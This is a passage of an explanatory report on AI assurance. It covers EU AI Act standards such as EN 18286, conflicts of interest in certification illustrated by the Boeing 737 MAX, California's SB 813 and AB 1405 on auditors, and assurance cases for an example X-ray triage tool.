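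Surve and colleagues also applied their method to the public record of an October 2023 accident in San Francisco, in which a Cruise robotaxi drove on with a pedestrian beneath it. Two of the findings were major nonconformities, one concerning what the company disclosed and the other how the car's software behaved after the collision. Both have the same grade in an audit, although fixing the first means changing how managers communicate and fixing the second means changing how the car drives.

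#### Why it does not show compliance with the AI Act

Article 17 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. The European Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001 could serve this purpose and ruled it unsuitable. It found basic differences in what the standard and the Act mean by "risk" and in what their management systems are for. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may therefore still lack the system that Article 17 requires.

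ISO's management standards define risk broadly, as the effect of uncertainty on what an organisation is trying to do. The Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm, so losing a big customer is a risk in ISO's sense but not in the Act's.

Even a suitable management-system standard would cover only Article 17 of the Act. The Act also has separate requirements for each high-risk system, covering areas such as its data, logs, human oversight and accuracy.

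### How a European standard gets its legal force

To show compliance with the Act, a provider can follow harmonised standards, which the EU has used to fill in the technical detail of its product laws since 1985. A standard becomes harmonised in five steps:

1. The Commission sends a request to one or more of the three recognised European standards bodies. For the AI Act it chose CEN and CENELEC, private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries.
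2. A technical committee writes the draft. CEN and CENELEC set up theirs, JTC 21, in June 2021. National standards bodies appoint the experts. Commission officials attend and advise, but they have no vote and do not draft.
3. The draft goes to a public enquiry. Anyone from a member country may comment, even without belonging to a national standards body, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), from the European Trade Union Confederation, points out. A formal vote normally follows.
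4. The Commission assesses the finished standard. Its checklist asks, for instance, whether the tests are reproducible and whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices.
5. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

Once a standard is cited, authorities must presume that a system complies if it follows the standard. The presumption extends only to the legal requirements that the standard covers, as the European Commission spelled out in its request. The European Parliament or a member state can object to a cited standard, and the Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

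Providers don't have to use harmonised standards, but proving compliance another way is harder and more expensive. The newsletter adamleonsmith gives the example of radio equipment, where certain cybersecurity duties had no harmonised standard until 2025. Until then, nearly all manufacturers had to plan on paying a notified body instead of assessing their own products.

### The AI Act's standards in late 2026

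By late October 2026 the Commission had cited one standard for the AI Act, EN 18286 (prEN 18286 in draft), which covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on July 12, and the citation took effect on October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates the effect of EN 18286, the first AI standard with legal force in the EU, when it announces that "This standard changes everything." EN 18286 does give companies a clear way to satisfy Article 17. Companies that already follow ISO/IEC 42001 need not start again, because *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), from the UK's standards body, BSI, says they can use a mapping between their existing system and the Act's obligations. But EN 18286 is a management-system standard,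 the kind that shows least about a product, and because it covers every sector, it cannot specify how often a diagnostic tool may miss a disease.

The other standards were still in development, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists drafts on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity, bias, dataset quality and conformity assessment. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. It points their developers to a code of practice, but following the code does not create a presumption of compliance.

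#### Why the standards are late

The Commission first asked for the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and the next one, in August 2025. The delay is one reason the EU postponed its requirements for high-risk systems.

The newsletter adamleonsmith cites four causes: the complexity of the work, limited resources, the need for agreement within one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory, and the Act's demand for standards in areas with no established good practice to write down. The last seems the most important, since more staff and more meetings would not fix it. JTC 21 also chose to do more of the work itself. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reports that the committee declined to develop two key standards jointly with the international bodies, ISO and IEC.

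In February 2025 about a dozen EU officials reviewed all the early drafts and found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each one covered.

EU standards are often late, and not only those for new technology. The revision of one cement standard has taken more than a decade.

#### Shortcuts and fallbacks

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided that they could publish a delayed draft standard without the formal vote if it does well in its public enquiry. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls the measure exceptional and temporary, and says the committee will deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version. The first version could therefore be published with faults that commenters have already pointed out. The Commission's own assessment should catch the worst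 of them, and an imperfect standard may still be better for providers than none, but the public enquiry is less useful if comments cannot change the text before publication.

The Act also allows the Commission to write its own rules, called common specifications, which bring the same presumption of compliance. Before it had cited EN 18286, the Commission said in reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry that it had no plans to do this. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards proved inadequate.

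A provider whose duties start in December 2027 can now rely on EN 18286 for Article 17. For the other requirements, it can work from the draft standards, but these may change, and following them gives no presumption of compliance. It should therefore keep evidence that would satisfy an authority even without reference to the drafts.

### An emotion-recognition system that its developers certified

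*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, January 2026) shows what a developer can do without harmonised standards. It uses a catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue is a detailed questionnaire about an AI system's fairness, reliability, autonomy and control, transparency, safety and security, and data protection.

The system was part of an art installation called RIOT, in which a film changes according to the emotion the software detects in a visitor's face through a webcam. Nobody maintained the original software any more, so Autischer and colleagues rebuilt it and assessed the rebuilt version. They then improved it with more varied training images and a much larger model, and assessed it again. They assessed only fairness and reliability.

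| Measure | Rebuilt original | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.9% | 68.2% |
| Confidence in its predictions | 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy (lower means more decisive) | 1.38 | 0.53 |

The system chooses among anger, fear, calm and surprise, so a model that gave all four equal probability would have a confidence of 25%. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probabilities, and with four choices its maximum is about 1.39. The rebuilt original therefore gave the four emotions almost equal probability for most faces, even though its top choice was right more than half the time. The original documentation reported accuracy but did not reveal this. Autischer and colleagues found it only by testing the model, which is good evidence against certifying from documents alone.

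The improvement is harder to judge than the table suggests. The two accuracy figures come from different sets of images. Some of the rise in confidence probably comes from a new method that trained the model to produce probabilities. If the 78.7% confidence figure is an average over all predictions, the model is now overconfident, since it is right 68.2% of the time.

The improved version met the reliability criterion because its accuracy was above the 60% minimum. It still misreads nearly one face in three, which may not matter in an art gallery but would matter a great deal in a police interview.

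It also passed the fairness assessment. Its accuracy was 69.8% for women and 66.2% for men, and the largest gap between racial groups was 7.85 percentage points, which Autischer and colleagues considered acceptable. For people aged 70 and over, accuracy fell to 45.6%, compared with more than 68% for younger people. The team could not find more training images of older faces, and reasoned that older people were not the installation's main audience. They said the problem would need fixing before certification for other uses. Software supplied the race, sex and age labels, so labelling errors could distort all these figures.

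They ran out of time before examining other parts of the catalogue, such as data protection, even though some had the same medium level of risk. They were also assessing their own work. They made clear that the result does not show compliance with the AI Act, because the catalogue is not a harmonised standard and completing it is not the procedure the Act requires. A provider would still need a quality management system, technical documentation, monitoring after sale and a formal conformity assessment. It would also have to check that its use is legal, since the Act bans most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.

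The exercise was probably more useful to the developers than a certificate would be to a buyer, because answering the questionnaire led them to find and fix problems.

### Who should write the standards

Harmonised standards have legal effects, but private organisations write them, largely out of public view. Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation, complained about this to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It argued that a few large companies dominate the work on AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working papers, make consultants name their clients, and balance the committee's membership.

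In a letter to the group, the European Commission (2025) at first wrote that it was not responsible for the content of CEN and CENELEC's standards or for how the two bodies developed them. It later told the Ombudsman that it did have a duty to monitor the work in detail, and that seven of its officials were registered as observers on JTC 21. It defended industry's large role, arguing that the work needs technical experts and that companies are the main users of the standards.

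It also disputed that industry dominates. In a survey that JTC 21 began in March 2025, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. A body representing small businesses leads the working group on risk and quality management. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group and, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning.

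The survey does not settle the matter, because an "independent" may be a consultant with industry clients, a tie the complaint wanted consultants to disclose. The committee's code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's affiliations, so an outsider can't check. A head count also shows little about who has the time to draft text and attend every meeting. The EU gives the four groups that represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment about €4.2 million a year between them, for work on all standards, not just those on AI. A large technology company could easily afford to spend that much on standards.

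There is also a legal dispute about secrecy. In 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that the public interest requires access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. The Commission replied that a draft is not law until it is cited, and that releasing working papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The Commission's position may be right in law, but it means the public has a right to read a standard only once the text is settled. The public enquiry partly makes up for this, though it does not reveal who argued for what.

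The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews standards properly before approving them. She still encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more openness. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced this request on November 27. Publishing affiliations and clients would take little effort, and the arguments against it look weak.

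If the government wrote the standards, somebody would be publicly accountable for them. But the Commission needed a dozen officials just to review the drafts. Writing them would take many more, and those officials would need technical knowledge that is mostly found in companies. Civil society groups have even fewer people. Leaving the drafting to a mixed committee seems sensible, provided that outsiders can see who is on it.

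#### Fairness in a technical standard

A deeper objection is that some of these questions are not technical, and more openness would not answer it. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory told Euronews that it was "deeply problematic" to hand public policy on fairness and fundamental rights to a private body, according to the unsigned article *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*.

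The X-ray tool illustrates the difficulty. Suppose it catches 90% of collapsed lungs and wrongly flags 10% of the other X-rays, for old and young patients alike. By these measures, it treats both groups equally. Now suppose that 20% of the older patients X-rayed have a collapsed lung, but only 5% of the younger ones do.

| Per 1,000 X-rays | Older patients | Younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lungs | 200 | 50 |
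| Correct alarms | 180 | 45 |
| False alarms | 80 | 95 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 69% | 32% |

A doctor can usually trust an alarm about an older patient, while most alarms about younger patients are false. The tool therefore treats the groups very differently by this measure. As long as the disease is more common in one group and the tool raises some false alarms, no adjustment can make it equal on both measures and keep it useful.

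A committee of engineers can define both measures and explain how to calculate them, but they cannot determine from their expertise which measure matters more or how large a gap the public should tolerate. The draft on risk management avoids the problem by letting providers set their own criteria, much as New York City's hiring law makes employers publish their ratios but sets no minimum. This keeps the committee from making policy, but it leaves the decision to the company selling the product.

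It would be better if lawmakers or a sector's regulator chose the measure and the limit for each important use, and the standard specified the test. Lawmakers and regulators have been slow to choose, partly because someone will object to any number they pick. Meanwhile, developers will keep deciding for themselves, as Autischer and colleagues did when they accepted a gap of 7.85 points between racial groups in their system.

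## Choosing and supervising the certifier

However good a standard is, somebody has to apply it to a particular system and decide whether the system passes. A government can give that job to five kinds of assessor:

- **The provider.** The company checks its own system and signs a declaration.
- **A private certifier that the provider pays.** The provider usually picks the certifier too.
- **A government agency.** Officials examine the evidence and decide.
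- **A delegate.** An employee of the provider makes findings on the regulator's behalf.
- **An assigned certifier.** A private firm does the work, but the regulator or another outsider chooses it, pays it, or both.

| | Expertise | Access | Capacity | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Usually the best | Complete | Grows with the company | Loses sales if the system fails |
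| Certifier the provider pays | Varies widely | What the client allows | Grows with demand, slowly | May lose the client |
| Government agency | Often thin | What the law lets it demand | Depends on its budget | Political pressure, closeness to industry |
| Delegate | As good as the provider's | Complete in principle | Grows with the company | The employer sets pay and promotion |
| Assigned certifier | Varies, and the match may be poor | What the law or contract allows | Same as other private certifiers | Smaller, but it may want other work from the industry |

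The engineers at the X-ray company from the previous section probably already know that its software struggles with bedside images. An outsider might need weeks to discover this, or might never do so. But the company loses sales if its engineers write it down.

A private certifier examines many companies' products, so it may recognise a mistake that is new to the company making it. But it depends on its client for information. The UK government described levels of access ranging from a model's inner workings to documents alone. A certifier with only the documents would have to trust the company's account of how its product performed with patients.

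An agency doesn't need the company's business, and a law can let it demand the test data, but staffing it is difficult. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) gives the state's limited resources and expertise as a reason for relying on independent auditors. Agencies also have conflicts of interest. Ministers may want a product on the market quickly, and officials who approved it may be reluctant to find fault with it later.

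In practice governments mix these types. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, proposed in June 2026 that qualified third parties should test the most powerful models and that the government should be able to block their release. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes his comparison to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft in the United States. The FAA is an awkward model in one respect, because it leaves much of the checking to the manufacturers' own employees.

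### Delegation and the Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft. From 2009, Boeing ran a unit of its own employees who could make many of the required findings for the agency. By the time of the 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees had this power, and an FAA office of fewer than 50 people supervised them.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing compensated with flight-control software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. False readings set it off repeatedly on Lion Air 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines 302 in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

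#### What the FAA delegated and what it did not see

The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. The delegated work included the approval of MCAS.

Boeing had changed MCAS by then. It first designed the system for unusual high-speed manoeuvres and let it move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. FAA flight-test staff knew about this, but the inspector general found that Boeing had not sent the agency certification documents describing the change. Key FAA engineers and the officials who set pilot training requirements did not know about it.

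A House of Representatives committee also found that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond to a false MCAS activation within four seconds. In a simulator, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and had judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA about this result. In 2013, Boeing staff had also discussed presenting MCAS to outsiders as part of an existing function, because a new function might require more certification work and training. One of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA agreed to this.

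These employees had the knowledge and access that outside certifiers lack. In a 2016 Boeing survey, however, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. The FAA also had no reliable way to notice that a system whose review it had delegated had become more dangerous. Each failure made the other worse, because the people best placed to warn the FAA worked for the company that stood to lose from the warning.

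Delegation can work. The FAA delegated approvals for decades while flying became much safer. Without delegation, it would have needed many more engineers or approved far fewer aircraft.

#### The reforms

Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. At large manufacturers, the FAA must now approve each delegate individually and assign them FAA advisers. Managers who interfere with a delegate's work face civil penalties. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can change an aircraft's path without a pilot's command. Before the FAA delegates the approval of critical design features, it must check the assumptions about how pilots will react.

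The duty to disclose directly addresses what the FAA missed. The conflict of interest is harder to remove, because Boeing still pays the delegates. In 2024, an expert panel created by the act reported that Boeing had reorganised the unit to leave fewer opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate, for example through pay.

A regulator that placed delegates inside an AI company would need to impose a similar duty to report changes, and probably a stricter one, because developers can retrain a model far more often than Boeing redesigns an aircraft.

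### When the client chooses the certifier

Unlike a delegate, an outside certifier doesn't work for the provider, but it usually has to win the provider's business. Providers' choice of certifier can therefore lead to leniency even without bribery.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 unsafe systems come up for certification. A strict certifier catches 60% of the unsafe systems it examines, and a lenient one catches 20%. If each examines 50, they catch 40 between them. But if providers know which certifier is lenient, and all those with unsafe systems choose it, it catches only 20. The overall catch rate halves, although neither certifier has changed its methods.

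The result is worse if a provider that fails can take the same system to the other certifier. An unsafe system then stays off the market only if both certifiers catch it. If their judgements are independent, both will catch 12 unsafe systems in 100, which is fewer than the lenient certifier would catch alone.

A strict certifier loses clients over time, which gives it a reason to become more lenient. Its staff may not notice the change, since each doubtful case gives them room to decide in the client's favor.

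#### Evidence from pollution audits

The best evidence that payment matters comes from Gujarat, India, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's environmental regulator to test a different arrangement. For a randomly chosen group of plants, auditors were assigned at random, a central fund paid them a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. In the second year, these auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

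Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit. The plants also polluted less, presumably because their owners expected honest reports.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show the effect of random allocation alone. Measuring pollution from a chimney is also easier to repeat than judging whether a company has controlled the risks of a chatbot. Still, the auditors had the same equipment under both arrangements, so a lack of skill does not explain the false reports.

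#### Remedies

The mildest remedy is to ban fees that depend on the result. This stops clients from paying more for a pass, but a certifier on a fixed fee still knows that a disappointed client may not return.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported that Anthropic's proposals of June 2026 include paying for evaluations with government money or a shared fund, so that evaluators do not depend financially on any one developer. A shared fund would help most if someone other than the developers decided how to spend it. If companies paid into it but still chose their own evaluators, lenient evaluators would still get more work.

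Having a regulator assign certifiers deals with that problem, but it works badly where few certifiers are qualified. The EU, for example, has too few of the notified bodies its AI Act needs. A random draw might also send a medical-imaging expert to assess a credit-scoring tool, so the regulator would have to draw from specialists in the relevant field.

Two cheaper measures would work even if providers still choose their own certifiers. Certifiers could report every refusal to a shared register, so that a provider could not apply to another certifier without the refusal being known. A regulator could also re-examine a random sample of certified systems and publish how often it disagreed with each certifier. The second measure looks the most useful, because it would also estimate how many unsafe systems each certifier misses. Nobody now has such an estimate for most AI assessments.

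### How accreditation checks a certifier

Accreditation is the usual safeguard when clients pay their certifiers. A certifier applies to an accreditation body for a particular scope, such as certifying AI management systems. The body's assessors read the certifier's procedures, check its staff's qualifications, review past files and watch its auditors audit a client. The certifier must correct any failings before the body publishes the scope of its accreditation. Assessors then return at intervals.

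The assessors work from an international standard, which differs with what the certifier does.

| Standard | Who it is for | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | Nobody who evaluated the product may make the final decision, and the certifier may not advise clients on the products it certifies |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems of any kind | The two-stage audit and three-year cycle already described for ISO/IEC 42001, and no consultancy for clients on their management systems |
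| ISO/IEC 42006 | Certifiers of AI management systems | Everything in 17021-1, plus AI knowledge among the auditors and rules on how long an audit should take |

A certifier accredited to 17065 could certify the X-ray company's software if its accreditation covered that type of product and a suitable standard existed. A certifier accredited to 17021-1 and 42006 could certify only how the company manages AI. Both could truthfully advertise themselves as accredited, so a hospital should look up both a certifier's name and the scope of its accreditation.

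All three standards allow clients to pay their certifiers. ISO/IEC 17021-1 acknowledges that these fees are a potential threat to impartiality, and requires the certifier to identify and manage such threats. Assessors can catch a certifier that sells advice to the companies it certifies, but they are less likely to catch one that gives regular clients the benefit of the doubt, because each decision may look reasonable in the file. Auditors will presumably also be most careful when they know an assessor is watching.

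Certifiers pay accreditation bodies, so the same conflict of interest can arise in accreditation. EU law limits it by allowing each member state only one national accreditation body, so a certifier generally cannot choose between accreditation bodies in its own country. In the United States, several accreditation bodies compete.

### California's two laws

California is setting up its own scheme for AI auditors under two bills that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026. SB 813 lets the state designate expert auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs), and AB 1405 requires auditors to register. The Government Operations Agency will run both programs.

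| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| What it creates | The status of IVO | A public registry of AI auditors |
| Who needs it | Nobody, it is optional | Anyone who sells or performs a covered audit |
| Does the state judge competence? | Yes, by criteria it has yet to write | No, it publishes what auditors tell it |
| Deadline | Criteria and procedures by January 1, 2028 | Registry by January 1, 2029 |

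A "covered audit" under both laws is one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs in order to comply with state law.

#### SB 813

According to the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a person, partnership, university, non-profit or company can become an IVO. Applicants must submit their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they plan to use. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, has enough technical experts, manages conflicts of interest, and is free from the control of the companies it assesses.

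An IVO may charge reasonable market rates to the company it assesses, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. This restriction is the mildest of the remedies above. The law does not require the state to assign or pay IVOs, so companies can choose among them.

The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation. The procedures have to consider:

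- failure to follow appropriate standards;
- material misrepresentation in an application, audit report or required disclosure;
- conflicts of interest that impair independence;
- poor documentation;
- conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence;
- lapses in cybersecurity.

Each IVO must report every year on its methods and on any changes in its funding that affect its independence. It may redact trade secrets and security matters, but must keep the unredacted report for five years.

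The 2028 deadline is for publishing the criteria and procedures, and the law sets no deadline for the agency to designate its first IVO. The law also does not require developers to be audited, by an IVO or anyone else, although an audit may count as evidence in a lawsuit.

Earlier drafts of the bill went further. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), one version had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. A later version created a state commission to write safety standards. The Business Software Alliance (2026), which represents large software companies, says amendments on August 24 removed the commission and the standards. The state will therefore designate people to assess AI but won't write its own standards for what AI should achieve.

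#### AB 1405

Registration under AB 1405 mostly requires disclosure. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists what an auditor must file: contact details, the California laws it audits under, any accreditations, a short description of its services, and a standard operating procedure. The procedure must name the standards the auditor uses and explain the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website.

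The rules on independence are more specific than those in SB 813. An auditor may not:

- have a financial, business or employment interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, though a reasonable fee for the audit is allowed;
- audit its own work;
- assign someone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit while working for the client in the past 12 months.

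People working on an audit may not seek or accept a job with the client during the audit, but they can take one the day after it ends. A 2025 draft would have made them wait 12 months, according to the California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization's *AB 1405* (2025). The 12-month wait would have been better, because the hope of a job can influence auditors even if they never mention it.

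Licensed accountants satisfy the independence rules if they follow their own profession's independence rules. If the agency finds that a licensed accountant has broken the law, it must notify the state's Board of Accountancy, which investigates. Other auditors can lose their registration after receiving written notice and a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision.

#### Whether a registry can come before standards

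The California Chamber of Commerce, the state's main business lobby, strongly opposed AB 1405. Its witness told a Senate committee in July 2025 that the bill was premature because no objective standards existed for judging an auditor's quality, and that a registry without such standards would encourage inconsistent audits and distrust (Citizen Portal, *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony*, 2025). The Chamber and its allies preferred voluntary assessments until the field had matured, according to the California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization.

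Supporters replied that the bill does not require anyone to be audited, and only makes auditors answerable for their work. The head of the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI laws, compared it to the auditing of company accounts and called it a good first step. TechEquity Action argued that a new field needs structure in order to grow. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, said that companies facing new duties to assess their AI would need to find auditors, and that a registry would show them who was available.

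The Chamber's position was also awkward. In a letter that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted, the Chamber and other trade groups complained that AI auditors lacked a framework to hold them accountable and keep them independent, but AB 1405 supplies part of that framework. If lawmakers cannot require audits until auditors are accountable, and cannot make auditors accountable until standards exist, they can do neither until somebody else writes the standards.

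But the Chamber was right about the gap. The final law requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available." When none are, careful and careless auditors alike can register, and they must then show their registration number in their advertising, where customers may easily mistake it for a mark of quality. The state will publish a disclaimer on its website, but few people who see the advertisements are likely to read it. The registry should be useful as a public record of auditors' methods, but being listed on it is not evidence of skill.

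The Business Software Alliance made a similar complaint about SB 813. It matters more there because the state does vouch for an IVO's expertise, yet the law sets no minimum experience and does not require accreditation or independently tested methods. The Alliance wanted California to rely on international accreditation instead. The agency could largely meet this objection itself by making accreditation one of its criteria where a suitable scheme exists. SB 813 already requires it to align with existing standards where practicable.

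Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that both laws were a first step towards future audit requirements. Under a draft federal bill from June 2026, a national centre would license IVOs and suspend those that broke the rules.

### Virginia's study

Virginia considered licensing IVOs and decided to study the idea first. As introduced, HB 797 would have let organisations apply to the state's information technology agency for a licence, according to VPAP's *HB797* (2026). The version that passed, in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), has a legislative commission study whether such a scheme is feasible and does not designate any IVOs.

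The commission had until November 1, 2026 to report. Its questions included whether an AI system's level of risk can be measured, what other states do, and what a scheme would cost. If it favoured a scheme, it also had to consider licensing and which agency could run the scheme. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* suggests that a licensing bill could follow in early 2027. It seems right to ask about measurement before creating licences, though this leaves AI auditors in Virginia unsupervised in the meantime.

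### The UK's choice to build a profession

In its September 2025 roadmap, the UK government considered three ways to raise the quality of AI assurance, but excluded the certification of AI products themselves.

Under **professional certification or registration**, individuals would show that they have the right skills. Certification usually follows training in a subject, while registration tests a person's existing knowledge and experience against a professional standard. The government's example was the UK Cyber Security Council, which has set such standards for cybersecurity professionals.

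Process certification would give an assurance firm a quality mark for a particular method, such as its way of testing for bias. Customers would know what they were buying, but firms often combine methods differently for each client. Certification can also be slow and expensive. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, it takes six months to a year on average.

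**Accrediting firms.** UKAS, the national accreditation body, would assess the firm itself. The government thought it would be hard to write general requirements for firms whose services vary so much.

The government chose the first because it thought the market was too young for the other two. It suggested starting with auditors, whose work is relatively well established. It also decided not to set up a regulated professional body immediately, since there was no agreed list of skills for it to test. Some certificates in AI assurance skills already existed, but no UKAS-accredited organisation issued them, and the government found their quality hard to judge.

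The consortium that will lay the groundwork began work in June 2026, with an initial term of one year. BCS, the professional body for IT, leads the consortium. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists the founding members, who include UKAS, the standards body BSI, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation. BCS had earlier called for AI assurance professionals to be registered, and it could gain members if registration goes ahead. It is also one of the few organisations with experience of running such a scheme.

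By September 2026 the consortium was still working on its voluntary code of ethics and skills framework, and on a guide to the information that assurance firms need from developers. techUK's *One year on* (2026) reports that the National Physical Laboratory had launched a Centre for AI Measurement, but that the sector still had no professional body to uphold standards.

Better-trained assessors would help, given how many firms say they cannot find them. The approach does less about conflicts of interest. Boeing's delegates were qualified engineers, and Boeing would still have paid them if they had signed a voluntary code of ethics. A mandatory code could do more if assessors, like doctors, could lose the right to practise for breaking it. They would then have something to lose by pleasing a client. The UK has no such sanction for AI assessors yet.

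## Building the assurance case

In many safety-critical industries, a company seeking certification gives the certifier an assurance case to examine. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in stated conditions. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date its formal introduction to the UK nuclear industry in 1965.

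An assurance case presents test results and explains why they are good enough. Suppose an X-ray tool caught 95% of collapsed lungs in a test. A reader still needs to know whether 95% is sufficient, whether the test images resembled the hospital's, and what happens to the patients the tool missed. The company has to answer those questions in writing, where others can challenge the answers.

### A case for the X-ray tool

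The example is again the X-ray company from earlier sections, with invented figures. Hospitals use its software to move X-rays with a suspected collapsed lung to the front of the radiologist's queue. The steps for building the assurance case mostly follow AMLAS, a method for the machine-learning parts of safety-critical systems that Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021).

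#### From the use to the requirements

The company first writes down where and how hospitals will use the tool. It is for chest X-rays of adults, taken standing or at the bedside, on three models of scanner. A radiologist still reads every X-ray the same day. Each detail limits what the company has to show. Scanners differ in the images they produce, so the claim doesn't cover a hospital that uses a fourth model. If a hospital stopped reading the unflagged X-rays, its radiologists might never find a collapsed lung that the tool missed, and the company would have to redo the argument.

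Next, the company looks for hazards. The obvious one is a missed collapse, which leaves a patient waiting in the ordinary queue. False alarms are also dangerous because they delay the real emergencies. The software could attach a flag to the wrong patient. Radiologists could also trust the tool too much and read unflagged X-rays carelessly, a tendency known as automation bias. A checklist can help the company think of more hazards. *The AI Assurance Landscape* (Ward, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) draws on about 50 existing documents to map 66 needs in 11 categories, including some an engineer might overlook, such as a way for people to seek redress.

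The company then turns the hazards into testable requirements. It starts with the hospital's need, whatever the technology, for a radiologist to reach every flagged X-ray within 30 minutes. Suppose 200 X-rays are waiting when the morning shift begins, four of them show a collapsed lung, and one radiologist spends two minutes on each. She can read 15 in 30 minutes. If the tool flags all four collapses, it can wrongly flag at most 11 of the other 196 X-rays, a false-alarm rate of about 5.6%. A rate of 10% would produce about 20 false alarms and increase the wait to 48 minutes.

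The same arithmetic shows that the tool can delay the diagnosis of a collapse it misses, a hazard that an accuracy figure would not show. The radiologist reads the 15 flagged X-rays first. If the order is otherwise random, she reaches the missed collapse about a quarter of an hour later, on average, than she would without the tool.

The company also needs a limit on missed collapses. Hawkins and colleagues suggest taking such limits from the existing system's performance, from standards, or from people who know the setting. They reproduce results for an eye-disease tool that wrongly classed urgent cases as routine 13 times, while one human specialist made the same mistake 20 times. Specialists vary, so outperforming one of them proves little. Suppose the company and its hospitals settle on catching at least 95% of collapses in standing patients and 90% at the bedside, even when the image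 is rotated by up to 15 degrees.

#### From the requirements to the evidence

Each requirement needs support from the data, the model and its users. To meet the bedside limit, the company needs plenty of reliably labelled bedside X-rays from all three scanners. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye scans in which the same model made 30% fewer errors against labels on which three specialists had resolved their differences than against labels set by majority vote. The developers also have to choose how suspicious an X-ray must look before the tool flags it, because a lower threshold catches more collapses but raises more false alarms. The tool may still miss up to one in ten bedside collapses, and those patients depend on the radiologist who reads the unflagged X-rays.

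The company collects three sets of X-rays. Developers train the model on one set and compare candidate versions on another. A separate team hides the third set from them until they have chosen a final version. Otherwise the developers could adjust the model to the particular X-rays it got wrong without fixing the underlying weakness. The separate team also looks for difficult cases, because its job is to make the model fail. (The next section works out how many X-rays a test needs.) Finally, two hospitals try the tool for six months, during which clinicians can overrule it.

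#### The claim and the attack on it

Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, which they wrote for the US Defense Department, give a general form for the top claim: within its defined scope, a system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks. For the X-ray tool, the top claim might read:

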